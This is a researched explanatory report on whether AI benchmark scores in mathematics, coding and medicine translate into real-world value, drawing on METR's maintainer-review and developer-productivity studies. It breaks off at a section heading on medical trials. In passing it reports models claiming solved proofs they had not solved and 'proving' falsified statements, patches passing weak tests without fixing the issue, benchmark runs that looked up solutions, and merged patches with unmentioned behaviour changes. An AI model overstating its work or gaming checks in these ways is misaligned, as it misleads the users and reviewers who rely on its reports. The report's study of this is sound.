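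Tier 4 became saturated in little more than a year, although its problems can take an expert weeks. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no model had solved, so Epoch declared the tier saturated. Some of the rise came from the corrections, but scoring near 100% on the remaining 43 problems is still a large improvement.

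### Right answers without proofs

A near-perfect score on one test does not mean a model will do well on a closely related one. By early 2025, the best models rivalled top human contestants on AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. Students who do well on AIME can qualify for the US mathematical olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs.

For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release, too soon for the first models tested to have trained on them. They eventually tested 11 models, and each attempted all six problems four times. Two judges independently graded every solution out of 7. All the judges had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

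Seven of the models averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42. In 168 attempts, they produced one perfect solution. The other four did better, mainly on the two easiest problems. Their scores were 8.0 for o4-mini, 9.1 for o3, 10.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.6, or 30%, for the May version of DeepSeek R1. That DeepSeek version came out after the contest, so its training data could have included the problems. Petrov and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by some of the same researchers, seems to contradict this, because it puts the best score among earlier models at just under 5%.

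The models almost always claimed to have solved a problem, whether or not they had. They often assumed that a pattern in a few small cases always held, which can produce the right number on AIME but is not a proof. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number was a solution, then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute habits like this one to training that rewards a single final answer. AI graders missed many of the faults, and one gave some solutions about 20 times as many points as the human judges had.

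Models soon got much better at proofs. Epoch AI notes that unreleased models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in summer 2025, and that some, such as Google's Deep Think, solved five of its six problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a DeepSeek model scored 86% on that December's Putnam, an undergraduate proof contest, which would have put it among the top three human contestants. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. The grading combined AI judges with careful human review. The AIME scores had therefore hidden a real weakness in proofs in early 2025, but the best models overcame it in about a year.

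### Uses of a full test

GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME, so the contest is now of little use for ranking the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* still recommends such contests for testing smaller models and for checking whether a new training method works. A high score on fresh problems is good evidence that a model can solve that kind of problem, but it can't show how much better one top model is than another, or whether either has related skills the test doesn't cover.

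MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark measures one of those skills. It takes statements from recent mathematics papers, makes them false, and gives them to models to prove. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 only 38% despite scoring 95% on the olympiad, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16%. Most models still had the habit Petrov's judges complained about, so a mathematician would have to check their proofs even when the models do very well in contests.

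Epoch's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had solved them when the test was made, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly reached the maximum score on Tier 4, solved two (3%). The low score may partly reflect the required format, since proofs must be in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When MathArena asked for Lean proofs of results from recent papers, GPT-5.5 scored only 17%, although it scored 74% on research-level questions that needed just a final answer.

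## Would code that passes the benchmark be accepted by a project's maintainers?

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to decide whether a code change passes, but no program can check everything that a project's maintainers want. They care whether new code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone.

### How the benchmark grades a patch

The full SWE-bench has 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). Epoch AI calls the hidden tests that should pass only once the reported problem, or issue, is solved "Fail-to-Pass", and those that check for new damage "Pass-to-Pass". A model's patch, or set of code changes, must pass every test in both groups, so a patch that fails one test out of forty scores the same as no patch.

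Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A Fail-to-Pass test might open 29 February 2024, and a Pass-to-Pass test might open 1 March. A patch that makes an exception for 2024 would pass both, but the program would crash again on 29 February 2028.

Real patches that are incorrect pass the tests in similar ways. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, which is easier than telling all correct fixes from all incorrect ones. One task changes how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database. The new method accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The benchmark tests only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches by AI agents passed without the conversion, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

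The team used language models to write stricter tests. They looked for code that the official fix affected but no test had run, wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had previously counted as correct for the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because a test written with the official fix in view can reject a different but valid solution. The team had models find and loosen such tests, but the models can make mistakes.

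Stricter tests would still check only what the code does. Two patches can behave identically even if one is ten clear lines and the other is a hundred lines copied from elsewhere in the project.

### A first comparison with human review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human judgment on 18 problems from two large open-source projects. Maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to solve them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

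Four of the 15 passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers spent on the original work.

The sample was tiny, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR used a basic harness and made little effort to elicit better performance. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, unlike many software jobs.

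### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, a documentation generator, and pytest, a testing tool. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the whole set.

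The AI patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of each issue. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, where they normally work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

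The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them not to reject a patch for lacking its own tests. This helped the models, because nobody had prompted them to write any. In the main analysis, a patch that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected.

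To measure how often maintainers reject good code, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so most of the rejected ones were probably close, and reviewers seem to disagree about the last details.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

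adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%, which is 34% divided by the human baseline of 68%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

### How large the gap is

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The two figures together give the underlying averages. If T is the average test score and M the average raw acceptance rate, then

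T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2

which gives M ≈ 23% and T ≈ 58%. So the maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, against 68% of the human patches. METR's summary is that about half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its standard error is nearly 7 points, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Recalculating the gap with those values gives 16 to 30 points.

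The measured gap would also be too large if the tests rejected many patches that maintainers would accept. METR had maintainers review 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and they found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). Correcting for this rate barely changed the results. The check is weak because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as almost 19%, and METR did not pick the patches at random. OpenAI found overly narrow tests far more often, but it looked only at tasks that its model kept failing.

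Maintainers complained that some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, that others solved the issue but broke something else, and that others did not solve it at all. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to patches that did not solve the issue. The problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

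METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Time horizon by tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 8 |

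These estimates are less stable than METR's usual ones. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length, so some horizons lie outside the range the data cover well. METR trusts the large difference between the columns but not the trend within either column.

### Whether the gap is widening

Acceptance rates also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR treats this as weak evidence. The trend rests on five models, and the standard error of 5.5 gives a plausible range of about −1 to 20 points a year for the difference. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero or negative.

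The trend also differed between projects. The gap between test scores and acceptance rates widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest. It narrowed by 12 points a year in scikit-learn, though with a standard error of 10. The gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, drew a bolder conclusion from the same data, that models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three patterns by fitting each to four of the five models and measuring how badly it predicted the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. No change predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single jump in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a steady rise.

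Five data points are too few to support this conclusion, and they fit a slow improvement about as well as none. Predictions that assume a steady rise typically miss by about 11 percentage points, and those that assume no change miss by about 10. Each acceptance rate comes from 95 tasks, so chance alone would move an adjusted rate by about 6 percentage points. The method's best fit also has no improvement from mid-2024 onwards, which contradicts the blogger's own view that there was a jump late that year.

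Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* raised other objections. One said the list blurred any trend by mixing Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with flagships, and that it stopped just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many programmers noticed a jump in quality. Another thought human pull requests might also be accepted less than half the time on the first pass. A third agreed with much of the argument and thought the steady gains had come from harnesses, while the models themselves had improved only in occasional jumps. The blogger had already acknowledged the claims about newer models, but replied that people had made similar claims throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully since.

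### What the study leaves open

METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises after feedback. A reviewer's note such as "use the existing helper function" might have fixed many of the patches rejected for style, and better prompts might have prevented some of those rejections. The study covers one benchmark and one harness. Some issues were old enough for maintainers to recognise the human patches, which could have raised the human baseline, and the lack of automated checks made reviewing less realistic. Maintainers' standards may also change as AI writes more of the code.

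Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, said that even a two- to tenfold shortfall closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder. At that rate, Claude 4.5 Sonnet would take 8 to 16 months to close the sixfold gap between its 50-minute horizon as judged by tests and its 8-minute horizon as judged by maintainers. This assumes that both horizons grow equally fast, which the study could not establish.

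METR's *Notes* list no repeat of the study with newer models. The nearest counterpart comes from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote down in advance the faults that would stop them from merging a patch, called blockers. Tests, scripts and language models then check each patch for blockers and lesser faults. A patch with any blocker scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for quality.

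One task is to write a single new function that handles every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output looks the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the message will split in two. The maintainer had specified that this flaw should block a merge.

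Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores when the benchmark was released in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores can't show whether METR's gap has shrunk, because the tasks are hard by design and there is no human baseline. Language models also do part of the grading, and Cognition sells a product in the field. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a revision gave a score of zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online, and that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

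Maintainers in everyday projects accept AI code more often than METR's did, merging 71% of the agents' pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). But merged code doesn't always work as promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents claimed would make programs faster. On the main workload, 18 met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Newly generated tests also found that 14 of the 30 changed the program's behavior in a way the pull request hadn't mentioned.

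## Did AI tools slow experienced programmers down, and do they still?

Maintainers can tell from a review whether a model's code is good enough to merge, but not whether a programmer finishes sooner by working with the model, which is a question of uplift. The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns a treatment at random. Here, that means randomly choosing which tasks a programmer may do with AI.

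METR ran a trial in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Its later data suggest that the tools were probably saving time by the end of that year, but METR doesn't trust its estimate of how much. Studies of companies in 2026 mostly find that programmers with AI produce considerably more code, with much smaller gains in finished software.

### METR's early-2025 trial

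*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who contributed regularly to mature open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

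Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in it. All the developers submitted their finished code to the project for its usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported how long the whole task had taken. They also recorded their screens.

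METR fixed the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, because AI can inflate other measures of output. A programmer with an AI tool might write 200 lines where 80 would do, or split one pull request into three, without getting more done. The time spent on a task chosen in advance is harder to distort.

The main result is the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

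The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the raw averages gave S = 34%. But the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. Corrected for this difference, the results showed that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39%.

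The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts, whom METR paid for accurate predictions, were even further off. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result are as follows.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
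| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and using it for many hours hardly changed their minds.

### Explanations for the slowdown

METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and used the 84 hours that passed its quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and a slightly larger share with no activity on screen.

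Becker and colleagues then went through 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when working alone would have been faster.
- They knew their projects very well. They slowed down more on the tasks they were most familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in them.
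- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay as it is.

The evidence on nine other explanations was mixed or missing. Waiting for the AI took only 4% of the time, and developers disagreed about whether the wait mattered. Developers who thought the experiment had made them use AI too often slowed down about as much as those who reported normal use. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have taken on larger versions of their tasks. But those who said they had done this slowed down less than the others.

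METR found evidence against the remaining six. For example, developers rarely used AI when it was off limits, with three cases in 54 recordings of such tasks. They also mostly used the best models available at the time, so the tools weren't out of date. Developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the labelled recordings where it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. The effect of actually using it was probably somewhat larger.

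### How strong are the objections?

The sample of sixteen developers is small, but randomizing AI use by task helped because METR could compare each developer's work with and without AI. The confidence interval starts at a 2% slowdown, so the data fit anything from almost no slowdown to a severe one. They are also too sparse for firm conclusions about subgroups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single piece of evidence for their explanations.

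Another objection is that the developers had too little practice with Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, although 93% had used language models. METR replies that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount, and that nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. That may be too little time for the benefits of practice to show. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed programmers at a software company for 28 months. Their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising for at least nine months.

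The projects were also unusual, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The company data fit this. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, while the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. The age of the code may not be the cause, He and colleagues add, because newer repositories also use more modern technology.

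Finally, the developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI. But METR found a similar slowdown when it measured the time in other ways, and it's hard to see why people who believed AI was helping would exaggerate how long those tasks took. The trial is therefore good evidence that early-2025 tools did not give these developers the speed-up they felt, and somewhat weaker evidence that the tools slowed them down.

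### Earlier trials that found gains

In 2023, Peng and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote a basic web server in JavaScript 55.8% faster than those without one. The server had to pass a set of tests that the programmers could see. Becker and colleagues object that most programming is nothing like this, and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. The task also required no knowledge of an existing project, whereas METR's developers knew their projects well and had AI tools that lacked this knowledge.

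Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), access to an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26.08%, and less experienced developers gained the most. The developers did their normal work, so the experiments were more realistic than the web-server experiment. But the researchers counted pull requests, which can increase if people split their work into smaller pieces.

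These results are compatible with METR's. A new employee spends much of the day learning how the code works, and an assistant that can explain it may save hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for five years already knows how it works, so the assistant helps less, and its mistakes take about as long to fix. METR chose experienced developers because earlier research had studied them less.

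### Why METR doubts its own follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that can work through a task largely on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The 57 developers included 10 from the original trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. They supplied more than 800 tasks, and METR again chose at random which ones they could use AI for.

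| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero effect. If the estimates for the original and returning developers were independent, the difference between them would be a little over twice its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks this time.

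METR thinks these numbers are unreliable and probably understate the time AI saved, because developers had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI, so the study lost some of the developers most enthusiastic about AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

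Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on seven of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other three, for an average saving of 18.5%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks to the experiment, the measured saving would be 5%.

The size of the bias depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they can. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested this with the new data. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving, compared with 6% across the whole sample. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, but the savings were modest. The analysis can't cover tasks that nobody submitted, such as the 20-hour one.

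METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier. Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Tasks had also become harder to time. If a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and the next 50 working on something else, it's unclear whether the task took ten minutes or an hour. METR considers these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

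Mainly on the basis of conversations with developers, METR believes that AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its experimental data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Relying on developers' accounts is awkward because the first trial showed that they can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower, and METR repeats that such reports can be unreliable.

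Turning down paid work is stronger evidence than a survey answer that people prefer working with AI, but it doesn't show that they are faster with it. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In the first trial, some developers said that AI made the work less tiring. That could lead someone to prefer using AI even if the work took longer, and might also explain why the work felt faster.

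METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would be less realistic than letting them bring their own. Having each developer work either always or never with AI would also solve that problem, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

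### Newer experiments

METR's second experiment seems to be the latest randomized one to time experienced programmers on work they chose. Newer studies of other aspects of working with AI also find that it helps less than users tend to think.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared robotics developers working with and without an agent on two "focus days" at a company. Only one task went as well or better with the agent on both days, and it consisted of highly repetitive code that the developers already understood. The agent had done better in the researchers' earlier work, in a cleaner, more benchmark-like setting. The researchers think inexperience with agents was a major factor. The gap in code quality and readability narrowed by the second day, but the gap in whether the code worked mostly remained.

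Time that a programmer saves on a first version can also be lost later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an online experiment, participants who used coding agents got their first task right more often, but they understood the resulting code less well and did no better when they had to extend it. They still preferred working with agents. A trial that only times the first version would miss these drawbacks.

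### When Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

A randomized trial compares working with AI to working without it, but most programmers now choose between a newer model with higher benchmark scores and an older one. A government order created an unusual chance to study that choice.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive made the company withdraw it from all customers, and access returned on 1 July. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used public GitHub records to test whether losing access affected the pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

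The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Suppose the share of pull requests that get merged falls from 93% to 90% among Fable 5 users when the model becomes unavailable, and from 92% to 91% among everyone else. The estimated effect of losing the model is a drop of 2 percentage points, because the rate would probably have fallen by the other point anyway.

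Hua found that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Among 1,208 developers who had switched to a newer Claude model at one of five other upgrades in 2026, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The new models in the upgrades Hua examined had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than the ones they replaced.

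Hua concludes that the benchmark gains did not turn into more finished work. But the merge rate could have risen by at most 7.3 percentage points, because before Fable 5's release its future users already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within seven days.

A rough calculation shows what to expect if the benchmark gain had carried over in full. Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and Fable 5 failed 20.0%, so the better model removed about 35% of the failures. Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything, even when they could. On average, the share of pull requests that named it was 54 points higher while it was available than during the suspension. If it also prevented 35% of the failures to merge, the expected rise is

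7.3 × 0.35 × 0.54 ≈ 1.4 points

This is the same as Hua's estimate. The match is partly luck, given how wide the interval is, but the result is as consistent with complete carry-over as with none. Many pull requests also go unmerged for reasons unrelated to the model, which would make the expected rise even smaller and harder to detect.

The five upgrades are a stronger test, because Hua compared pull requests that all named the old model with ones that all named the new one. Developers were already getting about 95% of their pull requests merged, so removing 35% of the failures would add nearly 2 percentage points, which is above the main interval. However, these developers chose when to switch, and their merge rate may have changed for other reasons. When Hua subtracted the change among developers who didn't switch and gave each person equal weight, the interval widened to −2.5 to +2.5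 points, which includes a 2-point gain.

Hua anticipated this problem and checked measures with more room to improve. About 75% of pull requests were merged within an hour, and access to Fable 5 changed that share by 0.0 percentage points (−5.8 to +5.8). After the upgrades, developers who switched got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). Fable 5's users did not slow down while it was suspended. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. These results make a large jump in output unlikely, although the weekly figure is consistent with a gain of 10%.

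A merge is also weak evidence of quality in this data, because it mostly shows that the author was satisfied. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, so outside reviewers might have seen differences between the models that the authors missed.

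Hua suggests that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. Judging by their pull request descriptions, they did not give the new models harder work after the upgrades. If so, Fable 5's benchmark lead may be real but come from problems that people rarely give it. The study covers only pull requests whose descriptions name the model, about 1% of the merged ones made with Claude Code, though their merge rates were similar to those of the rest.

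### More pull requests at companies

Companies can see who uses AI tools and how often, while outsiders have to guess from public traces. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They used the output of engineers who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. Adopters merged 24.0% more than this estimate (14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% across March and April, but the intervals overlap, so it didn't clearly fade.

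These engineers already had AI assistance in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from that. But they chose to adopt the new tools, and people often try a new tool when they have a lot of suitable work. When the researchers analyzed the data as if the tools had been introduced three months earlier, they found no effect (−1.1%), which makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their work.

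At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company provided AI tools without usage limits. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that rise would have happened without AI. To estimate how much, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The estimate depends heavily on the method. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the gain was 42% in the simplest model and 22% after allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month.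 Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods are too pessimistic because they attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to general changes in those months instead of to AI.

He and colleagues found little sign that people had met the company's target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, but some of the bug fixes may have repaired faults in the new AI-written code, and the researchers couldn't check this.

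The extra code also needed reviewing. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. Developers didn't undo merged changes more often than before, but bugs nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to change later wouldn't show up in that measure.

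### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that they also saw more new applications in software marketplaces, but no matching rise in total software use. This suggests that much of the extra code had little value to customers. Some of it may be small programs that people make for themselves, which would barely show up in total use.

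A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar pattern inside companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The study analysed records from more than 700 companies with over 700,000 employees, from 2021 to March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which teams completed tasks and larger features on their project lists did not change significantly, and neither did the tasks' size or complexity.

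Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. Reviewers left 35% more comments, and the share of pull requests they sent back for changes nearly doubled. Companies responded by having 14% more of their employees review code. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for some reviewing, but it wrote only 23.3% of the comments.

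## Why did medical exam scores not carry over to patients and clinicians?

Language models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but in several trials, people who used them made decisions that were no better or only slightly better than those of people who didn't. A person has to decide what to do with a model's medical advice, such as a patient deciding whether to see a doctor or a nurse deciding which test to order.

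### What an exam question supplies

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* that a typical exam question gives all the information needed for a diagnosis at the start and asks for one answer from a list. For example, a question whose answer is appendicitis might describe a 24-year-old man with a mild fever, a tender abdomen, a high white blood cell count, and abdominal pain that began around the navel and moved to the lower right.

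In a medical exam question, much of a doctor's work has already been done. A question about a man with stomach pain might include whether the pain has moved, what the doctor felt when pressing on his abdomen, and his blood test results, while leaving out irrelevant details such as his sore knee and new diet. A real patient may say only that his stomach hurts, and the doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when there is enough evidence to stop. The list of possible answers also helps, and models lose many points on medical exams when "none of the other answers" replaces the right one.

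An exam score is reasonable evidence that a model knows medical facts, but much weaker evidence that it can collect the facts about a patient or that a patient or clinician will use its advice well.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

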